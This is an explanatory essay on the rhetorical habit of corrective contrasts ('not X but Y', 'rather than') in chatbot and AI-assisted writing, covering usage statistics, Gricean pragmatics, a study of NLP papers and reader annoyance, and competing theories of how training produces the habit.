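Most people meet these figures in conversations with a chatbot, where they seem to appear much less often than the Graphite results might suggest. The Washington Post found variants of "not just X, but Y" in about 6% of ChatGPT's messages from July 2025. RTÉ Brainstorm, a commentary site run by the Irish public broadcaster, described the Post's findings that November and noted that the phrase was becoming more common.

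Converting this share into a density requires assuming a message length. If messages averaged 300 words and each affected message contained one example, 6% would amount to 2 per 10,000 words, close to the density that Bestvater and colleagues found on recent web pages. Even if messages were half as long, the density would be only 4 per 10,000. Chats also include code, recipes and one-line answers, which usually contain little rhetoric.

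The Post's figure has no human baseline, so it cannot show that ChatGPT overuses the phrase. It also describes models more than a year older than Astra. The Post's companion piece, *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for* (2025), drew on conversations preserved in the Internet Archive. The phrase count probably used the same collection. If so, it covers only chats that ended up on the public web, which may not be typical.

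A third estimate, between these extremes, comes from researchers at Pangram, which makes AI-detection software. They put the rate of "not just X but Y" in AI writing at three times the human rate, according to *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, an article in The Atlantic (Oremus, 2026). This is compatible with Graphite's figure of 12 because Pangram's covers one construction across AI writing in general, while Graphite's covers a group of phrases in the model family that uses them most.

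### What OpenAI has acknowledged

In the same Atlantic article, from July 2026, Laurentia Romaniuk, a product manager for model behaviour at OpenAI, called the habit "contrastive phrasing". She acknowledged that ChatGPT uses it too often, which can make its writing feel formulaic, and said that the company was working to broaden the chatbot's range. She suggested that users could set custom instructions in the meantime. This is the clearest confirmation from a developer that the overuse is real, though her statement does not explain the cause. Anthropic and Google did not respond to Oremus.

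The researchers he interviewed offered several explanations. Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, considers it plausible that human raters scored answers with the figure highly because a writer who discards one description for a better one seems to be thinking. He also warned of a loop in which AI judges rate the figure highly too, so the preference carries over from each generation of models to the next.

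Another theory attributes the figure to the way language models produce text, one token at a time. After "This is", a model has many possible ways to describe its subject, and most of them are risky. On this view, "not just" is a safe continuation that delays the choice. The obvious description can then fill X, which makes it easier to find a more striking one for Y.

Every model in Graphite's study writes one token at a time, so that can't explain why their habits differ widely, with Astra relying on "rather than" and Gemini on intensifiers. Base models also write this way, so if the method alone caused the overuse of corrective antithesis, they should overuse it too. Reinhart and colleagues found that the base versions of Llama 3 stayed close to human rates on most grammatical features, although they did not list corrective antithesis as a separate feature.

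A habit can spread through training without anyone intending it. In the past year, GPT-5.1 and several later models mentioned goblins far too often. Oremus traces this to a "nerdy" personality that OpenAI had offered in ChatGPT, whose tendency to mention mythical creatures apparently spread to OpenAI's other models. OpenAI retired the personality. Corrective contrasts are harder to deal with because answers more often have a good reason to say what something is not than to mention a goblin.

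## What a "not X but Y" sentence implies about the reader

Frequency counts treat a useful correction and an empty one alike. The difference lies in what a reader can infer from each, which a single example is enough to show. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How can I save more money?", and the answer begins:

"Saving money isn't about discipline. It's about design."

"Design" here means arranging for saving to happen automatically, for instance through a transfer on payday. The user hasn't mentioned discipline. According to *Not X, but When*, Chinese commentators likewise object to the equivalent Mandarin construction, mainly because X often seems to be a position no one has taken.

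The objection concerns epistemic stance, meaning what a wording conveys about how much the writer knows, how sure the writer is, and what the writer thinks the reader believes. A critic could read the savings answer as claiming that the user has been looking at the problem wrongly and the chatbot knows better. Neither of the answer's two sentences states this, so the objection depends on what they suggest.

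### What the answer asserts

The chatbot asserts only that saving isn't about discipline and that it is about design. Both assertions are vague, since "about" can mean that something is all that matters or that it matters most. Anything else the reader gathers is a suggestion, or what the philosopher Paul Grice called an implicature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives the example of Barb, who replies "I have to work" when Alan asks if she is going to a party. Alan will conclude that she isn't going, though she hasn't said so. If she knows that she is going, she has misled him without lying. A denial can also suggest more than it states. "He has not been convicted of a crime yet", an example from the same encyclopedia's article *Paul Grice*, is true of most people, but a listener will wonder about this one.

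Grice's explanation is that listeners assume speakers are cooperating, and so following certain maxims. A University of Washington handout lists these maxims, which include being relevant, giving no more information than the conversation requires, and saying nothing without adequate evidence. When a remark seems to break a maxim, listeners look for a further belief that would explain why a cooperative speaker made it.

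A chatbot's sentence can carry an implicature even if the chatbot doesn't mean anything in the way that Barb does. By the encyclopedia's account, a sentence can also carry an implicature if speakers customarily use sentences of that form to convey it. A reader who knows the custom can then draw the usual inference no matter what produced the words. Experiments would be needed to find out whether most readers do.

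### Five suggestions

The savings answer invites at least five inferences:

1. Somebody thinks that saving is about discipline.
2. The reader thinks so, or people in general do.
3. The writer has seen past this view.
4. Discipline and design exclude each other.
5. The claim about design needs no further support.

The user asked what to do, and "not discipline" doesn't answer that. Denying a claim is relevant only if somebody might believe it, so the reader infers that somebody does. The linguist Silvennoinen makes the same point in *Not only apples but also oranges* with the example of a green T-shirt. The shirt is not yellow, red or black either, but "My T-shirt is not yellow" tells a listener something useful only if the context has suggested that it might be yellow.

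The psychologist Peter Wason found experimental support for this in 1965. He showed people eight numbered circles, seven of one colour and one of another. If only circle 4 was blue and the rest were red, people processed "Circle 4 is not red" faster than a statement that one of the red circles was not blue. Wason called the first kind of statement a plausible denial, because the other circles lead people to expect red. His result shows that a denial is easier to process when it corrects an expectation. It only indirectly supports the idea that readers will imagine such an expectation when they can't see one.

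The linguists Martin and White (2005) argue in *The Language of Evaluation* that a denial always brings up the opposite claim in order to reject it. When the British Heart Foundation wrote in an advertisement that "There's nothing wrong with meat, bread and potatoes", it was responding to a belief that something is wrong with them. Sometimes the rejected belief belongs to a third party, as in their example of a defence minister who writes to *The Times* to reject an MP's criticism of the army's anthrax vaccinations. Another of their examples is a text on natural gas which mentions that the gas "is not poisonous". Nobody has claimed that it is, so the writer must expect some readers to think so.

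The savings answer doesn't attribute the view that saving is about discipline to anyone in particular, so it implies that the reader or people in general hold it. Martin and White mostly discuss texts for a mass audience, where a denial is useful if even a few readers hold the rejected view. A chatbot usually answers one person, and if that person doesn't think saving is about discipline, the denial corrects nobody in the conversation.

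The sentence can also imply something about the reader's feelings. Don (2017), in *Negation as part of the Engagement Framework*, studied about 55,000 words of written exchanges and argues that a negative can attribute an attitude to the reader without openly evaluative words, partly by drawing on shared cultural assumptions. People often treat discipline as a virtue and blame themselves for lacking it. The user might therefore infer that the chatbot thinks they have been blaming themselves, and could find this comforting or presumptuous.

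Denials like the one about natural gas also present the writer as knowing more than the reader and correcting a misunderstanding. Martin and White call such denials "corrective rather than confrontational" and think they can bring writer and reader closer, provided that the reader accepts the point and doesn't mind the writer assuming this gap in their knowledge. A chatbot often has little evidence about either condition. Anyone who asks for advice expects the adviser to know something they don't, but the savings answer also diagnoses an error in how the user thinks about saving.

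### Discipline and design as rivals

Silvennoinen defines a contrast as two alternatives for the same place in a sentence or situation. This suits a question with only one right answer, such as whether a party took place on Wednesday or Friday. But saving can depend on both design and discipline, since it takes some planning to set up a transfer and some restraint to leave the money alone. Presenting them as alternatives is a false dichotomy. It also leaves out income and rent, which for many people matter more than either.

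Silvennoinen considers the negated half of such a sentence redundant, meaning that deleting it wouldn't change the conditions under which the sentence is true. This is right for the party example, since "It was on Friday" already rules out Wednesday. But "Saving money is about design" doesn't rule out discipline, so the denial in the savings answer adds a second claim, probably the less defensible of the two.

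A defender could reply that the chatbot is only objecting to a choice of words. The linguist Laurence Horn named this use of "not" metalinguistic negation in 1985. *Metalinguistic negation and echoic use* summarises it as "I object to U", where U is something somebody has said. Someone who says a glass "isn't half full, it's half empty" accepts the amount of water but rejects the cheerful description. The savings answer could likewise mean that "discipline" is an unhelpful name for what saving requires, even if saving takes some effort.

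This reading removes the false dichotomy but makes the other problem worse, because it treats the sentence as an objection to someone's wording, and the user never mentioned discipline. Horn's account also doesn't fit every contrast. Silvennoinen cites work by James McCawley showing that only some are metalinguistic.

### How a contrast can pass for an argument

The second sentence, "It's about design", is what Martin and White call a bare assertion, a claim presented with no sign that anyone might disagree. They point out that the effect depends on what comes next, because a writer who goes on to give reasons is treating the claim as open to debate. If the savings answer continues with useful advice, the suggestion that the claim needs no support soon disappears. That suggestion is strongest when the contrast ends the answer.

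The contrast can also make an unsupported claim feel like a conclusion. In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle lists this among the ways a speaker can seem to have argued for something. Real arguments often end in a short, antithetical statement, so listeners may take any such statement for the end of an argument. His example, which is also a tricolon, is "some he saved—others he avenged—the Greeks he freed". The speaker has already established each part, but putting them together seems to prove something new.

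The savings answer rejects discipline as if that supported design, as though the chatbot had considered two candidates and eliminated one. Elimination is sound when the list of candidates is complete and there is a reason to reject one. Here the list is incomplete, and the answer gives no reason to reject discipline.

### What the writer can take back

Grice's test for an implicature is whether the speaker can cancel it without contradiction. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all do, but the speaker can add "indeed, all do". A presupposition, which is something a sentence takes for granted, is harder to cancel. eCampusOntario's textbook chapter *Pragmatics and the Cooperative Principle* gives "Lou stopped smoking, but they didn't used to smoke" as an example of a failed cancellation.

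A writer can easily cancel the suggestion that the reader is mistaken by adding "you probably know this already", or "contrary to what some budgeting guides say", which directs the correction at someone else. Adding "as many savers find out for themselves" removes most of the claim to special insight. Giving a reason after the second sentence shows that the writer thinks the claim about design needs support.

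The suggestion that somebody holds the rejected view is harder to remove. "Nobody thinks saving is about discipline, and it isn't" doesn't contradict itself, but the reader will wonder why the writer brought it up. The denial has also made the reader think about discipline, and no addition can undo that.

The "not X but Y" form itself rules out discipline. If the chatbot adds "and it's about discipline too", it contradicts its first sentence, unless the reader rereads "isn't about" as "isn't mainly about". "Or" only suggests that one option excludes the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, "Bill will visit France or Germany this summer", the speaker can add that he will visit both. The chatbot's sentence also suggests that only two things matter, but the chatbot can easily cancel that suggestion, for example by adding "and income".

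The false dichotomy is harder to fix than the apparent condescension. A polite introduction can remove the condescension, but the sentence still rules out X, so a writer who thinks both X and Y matter needs a different construction.

### Three rewrites

The first rewrite, "Saving money is about design," keeps only Y. It no longer rules out discipline or attributes a mistake to anyone. It is still a bare assertion, and its vagueness is now more obvious. The original's contrast with discipline was useful because it suggested that "design" meant something that works without willpower.

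The second version gives a reason: "Saving is largely a matter of design. If your bank moves money into a savings account on payday, you will be less tempted to spend it." This explains "design" better than the contrast did and gives the user something to do.

The third version changes the user's message to "I can never save anything. I just have no discipline", but keeps the chatbot's original two sentences word for word. The table shows which suggestions remain.

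| Suggestion | Y alone | Y with a reason | Original wording as a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody thinks saving is about discipline | No | No | Yes, the user has said so |
| The reader thinks so | No | No | Yes, for the same reason |
| The writer has seen past this view | No | No | Yes, as an open disagreement |
| Discipline and design exclude each other | No | No | Yes |
| The claim about design needs no support | Yes | No | Yes |

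When the original wording corrects something the user said, it still carries all five suggestions, but those about the user's beliefs are now accurate. The claim to know better is also easier to accept, because the chatbot is disagreeing with something the user said and can defend. The wording still presents a false dichotomy and gives no support for its claim. "Discipline may matter less than you think", followed by the advice about payday, would correct the user without either fault.

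### The case for the figure

People often ask for advice because a wrong assumption has misled them. For example, a user who believes they are weak-willed, and is told only to set up a bank transfer, may do so and still believe it. An adviser who names the assumption can change how the user understands the problem, and a "not X but Y" sentence does this quickly.

The user does not have to state the assumption first. The idea that saving takes discipline is so familiar that an adviser can reasonably expect it. People also reject unstated positions in ordinary conversation. Doran, Martin and Zappavigna, quoted at length in the Negotiating Social Relations blog post *Rebranding A Discretionary Response As Context* (2025), analysed an exchange in which a mother and her daughter Kristy each reject positions that the other has not yet put forward. But a chatbot may have only a one-line question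 to go on, without the years of evidence a mother usually has about what her daughter is likely to say.

"Not just X but Y", which Silvennoinen calls an additive contrast, avoids much of the criticism because it accepts X. "Saving isn't just about discipline, it's about design" grants that discipline matters, so it doesn't create a false dichotomy. The reader may still infer that somebody thought saving was only about discipline, but that is a smaller mistake to attribute to anyone.

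Eryk Salvaggio offers a broader defence in *It's Not Just X. It's Y* (May 2026), published in his newsletter, Cybernetic Forests. He points out that no one called John F. Kennedy a lazy writer for "ask not what your country can do for you", and argues that "any rhetorical device is only as lazy or inspired as what it contains". He describes two friends trying to remember when they saw a weird dog. One suggests Thursday, but the other says he was out of town that day. They settle on Wednesday, a friend's birthday, until one of them remembers that the party was on Friday and that they saw the dog on the way there. They reach the answer by repeatedly rejecting one day in favour of another.

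Salvaggio fears that if people shame writers for anything that resembles AI text, writers will avoid these structures and lose some of the tools of critical thought. He has felt this pressure too. The writing software Grammarly flagged 27 passages in one section of his essay as likely to look machine-written, and he paid the detection company Pangram $20 to confirm that it wouldn't flag a journal article he had written himself.

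His argument is a good reason not to judge a text by its constructions alone. In the dog conversation, however, somebody has proposed Thursday, the friend gives a reason for rejecting it, and the sighting can have only one date. The savings answer has none of these features, and a critic can object to contrasts that lack them without objecting to how the friends reason. The friends could also avoid the figure, for instance by saying "I was away on Thursday, so let's try Wednesday". Salvaggio's examples show that detection software pressures writers to change their wording, but not that anyone has begun to reason less well.

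Salvaggio also suspects that the figure comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The automatic check ignores style, but a model that reaches correct answers by talking through alternatives may learn to favour the language of correction. He presents no measurements for this. In *The OpenAI house style is exhausting*, the software engineer Goedecke had the contrary impression that OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3, used punchy one-liners and oppositions less than GPT-4o did. Casual observation can't settle the matter, but if training in reasoning were the main cause, those models should have used the figure at least as much as GPT-4o.

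### When the charge holds

A writer can fairly be accused of implying superior insight when they attribute a mistake to readers who have given no sign of making it, and offer only the contrast as evidence that it is a mistake. The accusation is fair if the chatbot gives the savings answer and stops there. If it goes on to explain how a payday transfer works, it has supported the part about design, and the remaining fault is a presumptuous opening. The same two sentences would be easier to defend in a magazine, where some readers probably do believe that saving is all about discipline.

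An unlicensed correction, where nothing in the context has raised X, is harder to excuse. The worst case is when X is a straw man that no competent person would believe. For example, "Saving money isn't about magic. It's about planning" gives the writer credit for rejecting an idea that nobody holds.

A correction can be rude even when the reader has given grounds for it. Goedecke quotes a Reddit comment, which he is sure ChatGPT wrote, telling someone who had quarrelled with an ex's new wife: "You're not the bigger person. You're just louder." The comment is a harsh reply if the poster had claimed to be the bigger person; otherwise, it rejects a boast the poster never made.

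## "Rather than" in research papers, and which uses annoy readers

The savings answer is an invented example, and readers might not mind such contrasts in real prose. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied this in research papers on natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language. They counted "rather than", asked which uses annoy readers and what those uses have in common, and tested whether raters and reward models favour the phrase. In "X rather than Y", Y is the rejected alternative.

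### How common the phrase has become

Zamaraeva and colleagues compared 4,744 papers that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) published in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, with 1,821 papers in the ACL's format posted to the preprint server arXiv between January and September 2026. The rate of "rather than" rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 uses per 1,000 words. The phrase appears in 36% of the 2019 papers and 94% of the 2026 papers. No 2019 paper uses it more than 12 times, but one from 2026 uses it 69 times, or about once every 170 words.

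Writers switching from similar phrases explain little of the rise in "rather than". "Instead of" fell from 0.165 to 0.105 uses per 1,000 words and "as opposed to" from 0.025 to 0.007, but together these declines equal less than a tenth of that rise. "X, not Y" rose from 0.049 to 0.201. The true increase is probably steeper, because only 38% of the matches in the 2019 papers were real contrasts, compared with 94% in 2026. "Not only X but Y", which is closer to the best-known chatbot cliché, rose by only about half.

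Zamaraeva and colleagues measured how often AI models use the phrase when they write alone by giving them the titles and abstracts of real papers and asking for the full text. OpenAI's models worked from 400 papers, half from each period, and Claude and the open model Tülu 3 worked from 100 of these. The table shows the rates in the first drafts.

| Writer | Uses per 1,000 words, 2019 titles | Uses per 1,000 words, 2026 titles |
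|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.04 | 0.21 |

GPT-6 Sol used "rather than" about twice per 1,000 words, 18 times the rate in the 2019 originals. GPT-4o, from 2024, used it no more often than the originals did, so the habit seems to be fairly new in OpenAI's models. All the models used the phrase more often when working from 2026 abstracts, perhaps because those abstracts already contained it.

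The 2026 authors used the phrase about as often as Claude did. Many of them may have had help from a model like Claude, or they may have picked up the phrase from their reading. Other evidence suggests that AI-written papers are common. NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, used Pangram's detection software to screen submissions to its 2026 position paper track and decided to reject 178 of them (18.4%) under its policy on AI use.

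Authors don't usually remove "rather than" when they revise. In 793 papers with more than one version online, the average rate of use rose slightly, from 0.921 to 0.988, although it fell in about as many papers as it rose in. Zamaraeva and colleagues drafted parts of their paper with Claude and report that they later removed ten uses of the phrase.

### Which uses annoy readers

Two of the study's authors, A1 and A2, labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase. Each saw one sentence at a time, with the sentences around it, and marked the use as legitimate, annoying or unsure, or marked the text as too garbled to read. Their instructions were to go with their reaction without working out the reason for it. The sentences came in random order, and neither annotator could see the source or the other's labels.

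A1 found 1.6% of the 2019 uses annoying and 11.5% of the 2026 ones. A2 found none of the 2019 uses annoying and 8.3% of the 2026 ones. In a separate sample from papers that used the phrase at least 35 times, both found 12% of the uses annoying.

The annotators expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more, and hiding the source may not have fully removed this bias. NLP has changed so quickly that a sentence's topic can reveal when it was written. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, compared ACL papers from before and after ChatGPT's release and found that "embedding", for example, had become less common and "prompt" more common. A1 and A2 may sometimes have recognised a recent paper from such words.

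Another researcher labelled 51 of the sentences and reacted very differently, finding 12 of 16 uses from 2019 and 17 of 26 from 2026 annoying. Zamaraeva and colleagues report these labels but exclude them from their analysis. The labels are too few to overturn the main result, but they show that some readers dislike the phrase in older and newer papers alike.

A1 and A2 also rarely agreed on which uses were annoying. Of the 989 sentences that both could read, 91 annoyed A1 and 66 annoyed A2, but only 19 annoyed both. If they had chosen at random, about six would have. Researchers usually measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa:

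kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A1 and A2 agreed on whether a sentence was annoying for 88.0% of the sentences, mainly because most sentences annoyed neither of them. Two people labelling at random, but using "annoying" as often as A1 and A2 did, would agree on 85.4%. Kappa is therefore (88.0 − 85.4)/(100 − 85.4), or 0.18, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

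A2 labelled fewer uses annoying than A1 did, and only 29% of those also annoyed A1. If A2 were simply more tolerant, nearly all of them would have. Inconsistency accounts for some of the disagreement. When 80 sentences came up again later, A1 gave 76% of them the same label and A2 gave 84%. The two also seem to dislike different things. "Rather than" opened the sentence in 15% of the uses that annoyed A1, but in only 3% of those A1 found legitimate. A2 more often objected to contrasts between adjectives, such as "implicit rather than explicit".

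Low agreement is normal for judgements like these. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked three professional copy-editors whether news articles and short answers were "slop", a popular word for low-quality AI text. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11, although they often highlighted the same passages as faulty.

### From single uses to whole papers

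Even if only one use in ten is annoying, a paper that repeats the phrase is likely to include one. Suppose each use has the same probability p of annoying a reader, independently of the others. The chance that a single use is fine is 1 − p, and the chance that all k uses in a paper are fine is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one annoying use is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

For A1, p is 0.115. The median 2026 paper has six uses, which gives it a 52% chance of containing one that annoys A1. A paper with 20 uses has a 91% chance. Zamaraeva and colleagues applied the formula to each paper's actual number of uses. They estimate that 51% of the 2026 papers contain a use that would annoy A1 and 42% contain one that would annoy A2, compared with about 1% or fewer of the 2019 papers.

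More frequent use and a larger share of annoying uses both contribute to this increase. If the 2026 papers averaged eight uses but each use annoyed A1 only as often as in 2019, at most about 12% of papers would contain an annoying one. If papers averaged 0.65 uses, as in 2019, but each use was as likely to annoy A1 as in 2026, under 8% would.

The estimate for A2 is probably too high. The uses that annoy A2 tend to come from the same papers, so fewer papers contain one than the formula implies. The labels for A1 show no clear sign of this clustering.

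However, the annotators read isolated sentences that they knew would contain the phrase, not whole papers, and someone reading for content might pass over many uses that annoyed A1 or A2. In a second part of their study, Miletić and Falk asked 20 NLP researchers to compare human-written passages with versions that GPT-3.5 had polished. The researchers tended to find the polished versions clearer and more exciting, even though GPT-3.5's edits tend to add negations. GPT-3.5 is older than GPT-4o, though, so it may not have used "rather than" as often, and readers might react differently to edits by a newer model.

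### How writers present the rejected alternative

Annoying and legitimate uses of "X rather than Y" differ most consistently in how favourably the writer presents the two alternatives. GPT-6 Sol, which was not given the annotators' labels, rated X and Y separately in each passage, from −2 (clearly disparaged) to +2 (clearly favoured). The gap is X's rating minus Y's. For example, "meaningful signals rather than artifacts" praises X and disparages Y, so if X scored +1 and Y −1, the gap would be 2. A plain choice of method, such as "we use the largest configuration rather than summing across all configurations", should have a gap close to zero.

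The average gap was 2.21 for uses that annoyed A1 and 0.86 for uses A1 found legitimate. For A2, the averages were 1.62 and 0.94. Zamaraeva and colleagues had predicted this difference and recorded the prediction before running the test.

Some of the difference comes from sentences where the writer prefers Y, such as "prior work optimizes X rather than Y" when Y is the authors' own approach. These sentences have a negative gap and make up about a fifth of the legitimate uses but few of the annoying ones. Without them, the averages are 2.41 and 1.89 for A1, and 2.30 and 1.93 for A2. The difference is then at most about half a point, but still statistically significant for both annotators.

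Claude rated some of the same passages and gave similar scores, so the result does not depend on GPT-6 Sol alone. But the gap only weakly predicts whether a particular use is annoying. In a sample that Claude also rated, an annoying use had a larger gap than a non-annoying one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

As "X rather than Y" has become more popular, writers have also used it more often to present Y negatively. They did so in 42% of uses in 2019 papers and 55% in 2026 papers, while GPT-6 Sol did so in 73% of its own uses. At least in these three groups, papers with more of these contrasts also tend to have harsher ones.

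### Are the rejected alternatives straw men?

Some of the annoying sentences reject something no researcher would defend. A1 and A2 both disliked "this is counted rather than assumed" and "reflects clarity rather than circular validation". No author would admit to circular validation, so denying it tells the reader little and hints that others might be guilty of it.

To test whether this is a general pattern, four people judged whether Y was a straw man in 121 of the 2026 sentences. They used the definition given earlier and did not see the annoyance labels. Two of the four were A1 and A2, so Zamaraeva and colleagues compared each annotator's labels only with the other three people's judgements. On average, those three saw a straw man in 28% of the uses that annoyed A1 and 12% of those A1 found legitimate. For A2's labels, the figures were 56% and 22%, but the 56% is based on only nine annoying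 uses.

The coders applied the definition very differently. In 151 sentences, including a practice set, they found 42, 7, 40 and 12 straw men, and kappa between pairs of coders ranged from 0.10 to 0.27. The result therefore supports a link between straw men and annoyance but doesn't reliably show how common straw men are. The labelling instructions may also have strengthened the link. Their example of an annoying sentence used the phrase "accurate, reliable results rather than inaccurate, unreliable ones", which could have taught A1 and A2 to look for straw men.

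### Disavowals

In a disavowal, writers qualify the status of their own claim, usually by declining to make a stronger one. A typical example is "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". Claude and GPT-6 Sol classified the uses separately, and Zamaraeva and colleagues counted a use as a disavowal only if both models did.

In most corrective contrasts, writers suggest that they know better than somebody else, whereas in disavowals they admit that they know less than readers might have assumed. Researchers who say they measured "meaningful signals rather than artifacts" present themselves as having avoided a mistake. Those who offer "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism" admit that they haven't tested the mechanism. A1 also counted some less modest sentences, in which writers defend a claim against a weaker reading and ask for more credit, such as "a general method rather than one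 calibration procedure".

The models classified 90 uses of "rather than" from 2019 papers, and none was a disavowal. Disavowals made up 11% of the uses in a sample of 2026 papers and 28% of GPT-5.6 Sol's uses. A1 found 52% of the disavowals in this set annoying, compared with 9% of the other uses. A2 found 21% of the disavowals and 5% of the other uses annoying. In another sample, the difference for A2 was smaller and could be due to chance.

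Modest uses of "rather than" annoy readers more than claims of superiority do, possibly because many disavowals are unlicensed corrections. If nothing in the paper has suggested that the researchers tested the mechanism, denying it corrects a misunderstanding the reader never had. "We have not tested this mechanism" gives the same information without implying that anyone thought otherwise. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that a single disavowal may come across as careful and honest, and that readers become annoyed only when the pattern recurs throughout a paper.

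Models produce more disavowals when they revise. In the experiment, GPT-4o reviewed each draft, and the model that wrote it then revised it. If the review called for new experiments, which the model couldn't run, its instructions were to "adapt the claims and limitations honestly". A disavowal is an easy way to do that, so the increase may partly reflect the prompt.

### GPT's harsher contrasts and Claude's milder ones

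When Claude writes "rather than", it disparages the rejected alternative much less than GPT-6 Sol does. If the disparagement annoys readers, Claude's uses should bother them less. Zamaraeva and colleagues tested this on another set of uses, which only A1 has labelled so far.

| Source | Annoying to A1 | Disavowals | Average gap between X and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 papers | 4% | 0% | 1.22 |
| Claude, first drafts | 10% | 11% | 0.81 |
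| Claude, revisions | 23% | 23% | 0.81 |
| GPT-6 Sol, first drafts | 24% | 6% | 1.88 |
| GPT-6 Sol, revisions | 16% | 26% | 1.84 |

Claude's first drafts fit the prediction, with a small gap and fewer annoying uses than GPT-6 Sol's. The gap is just as small in Claude's revisions, but annoying uses are more than twice as common. Stance alone is also hard to accept as an explanation for the 2019 papers, which have a larger gap than Claude's but almost no uses that annoyed A1.

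Disavowals seem to explain most of the change in Claude's papers. Revisions multiply the odds that A1 finds a use annoying by about 2.5, but controlling for whether the use is a disavowal lowers this to about 1.8, which is no longer statistically significant. Disavowals themselves multiply the odds by about 24. The size of the gap does not improve the prediction.

The explanation does not fit GPT-6 Sol. Disavowals rose from 6% to 26% of its uses when it revised, while annoying uses fell from 24% to 16%. With only 50 uses in each group, the fall in annoying uses could easily be chance. The two models that classified the uses also disagreed about many from GPT-6 Sol's first drafts, so the 6% may be too low.

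These results are more tentative than the earlier ones because they rest on the reactions of one person, A1, an author of the study who reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase while labelling. Zamaraeva and colleagues also came up with the category of disavowals after reading labelled examples, although its link with A1's annoyance held in two sets of sentences they hadn't used to create the category.

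### A sign of AI that misleads readers

Readers might dislike "rather than" simply because it makes them suspect that a machine wrote the text. Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore asked people to guess who wrote short passages from the papers, on a four-point scale from "human" to "LLM" (large language model). A1 thought 47% of the 2026 passages were probably written by AI, and A2 thought 27% were, compared with 7% and 0% of a small number of 2019 passages.

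Two researchers who had not taken part in the main annoyance labelling judged 303 passages. Neither did better than chance at telling GPT's writing from the 2019 papers, but the phrase itself influenced both of them, as the table shows.

| Passages | First researcher suspected AI: with "rather than" / without | Second researcher suspected AI: with "rather than" / without |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 papers | 41% / 21% | 24% / 11% |
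| 2026 papers | 48% / 20% | 46% / 25% |
| GPT papers | 37% / 22% | 43% / 22% |

Every suspicion of this kind about the 2019 papers was a false alarm, because those papers were written three years before ChatGPT. The second researcher suspected GPT passages with the phrase more often than 2019 ones, but the study found no reliable difference between GPT and 2019 passages overall.

Readers are often poor at detecting AI writing in other settings too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six earlier experiments in which 4,600 participants judged AI-written self-descriptions with only 50–52% accuracy. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) asked 33 people with machine-learning expertise whether research abstracts were by a person, by a Llama model, or by a person with edits from the model. The participants were right in 35 of 98 cases (36%), when guessing would give 33%.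 One participant blamed a model for "unnecessarily complicated phrases" that a human had written.

Some people do much better. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) reports that five people who had used language models extensively for writing caught 92.7% of AI-written articles and wrongly flagged only 3.3% of human ones. The two researchers in the "rather than" study also use AI in their writing, but they saw passages of a few sentences, while the five experts read whole articles. A longer text contains more clues, so readers have less need to rely on a single phrase.

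Suspicion of AI doesn't fully explain the annoyance either. A2 found annoying uses somewhat more often in papers that seemed AI-written, but A1 did not. Neither found "rather than" more annoying when it appeared near other familiar signs of AI, including several groups of tells that Druck identified.

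## What human raters and reward models favour

Preference tuning is meant to produce answers that people like, so it is surprising that recent models rely so heavily on "rather than", a phrase that annoys some readers. Researchers and commentators have offered five main explanations for why models use corrective phrases like this. Several could be right at once, but they involve different stages of training. Zamaraeva and colleagues ran four tests that help distinguish them, using "rather than" as the main example.

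### The rival explanations

The simplest explanation is that models copy their training text. Boggia suspects promotional web text in particular, where he thinks the figure is associated with high engagement. Oremus points to famous slogans, such as a frozen-pizza brand's "It's not delivery. It's DiGiorno" and the football coach Vince Lombardi's "winning isn't everything; it's the only thing". Models also learn from text that other models wrote. Elyas Masrour, an engineer at Pangram, told Oremus that this makes a habit very hard to remove once models have it. Copying from older models explains how a habit spreads, but not how it started.

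Boggia thinks the raters are probably the decisive influence. He thinks they prefer answers that sound confident and committed, and that few things sound as confident as replacing a modest word with a grander one. Chakrabarty's theory is that they reward an impression of nuance. Raters should favour "not only X but Y", which builds on X, if they want confidence, and forms that reject X if they want nuance.

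Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that models are trying to appear calibrated. Writers are well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the claims they make with 90% confidence are true. That is hard to achieve, but a model can look careful by disavowing stronger claims. A rater who judges one short answer at a time doesn't see how these disavowals accumulate in a long text.

Salvaggio's rival theory, in Cybernetic Forests, is that models learn the language of correction from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. He points to words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "because", which start new lines of reasoning and are rewarded when the answer is correct. Boggia agrees that a phrase like "wait, let me reconsider" can help, because it makes different continuations more probable. But he cites research by Huang and colleagues in which models often failed to correct their own reasoning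 without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. Salvaggio's theory also depends on the habit spreading from problem-solving to ordinary prose.

The last explanation concerns how models produce text. Boggia thinks the relevant difference between models and human writers is editing. A human writer can draft three corrective contrasts and cut two before anyone sees them, while a model's first draft goes straight to the reader. Common methods of choosing the next token also favour highly probable wording, and therefore stock phrases. Boggia believes that both effects only amplify a habit that comes from training. He rejects the idea that a model has to correct itself in the open, as a speaker does, because it can't delete a token it has already written. A well-trained model, he argues, usually produces the word it needs the first time.

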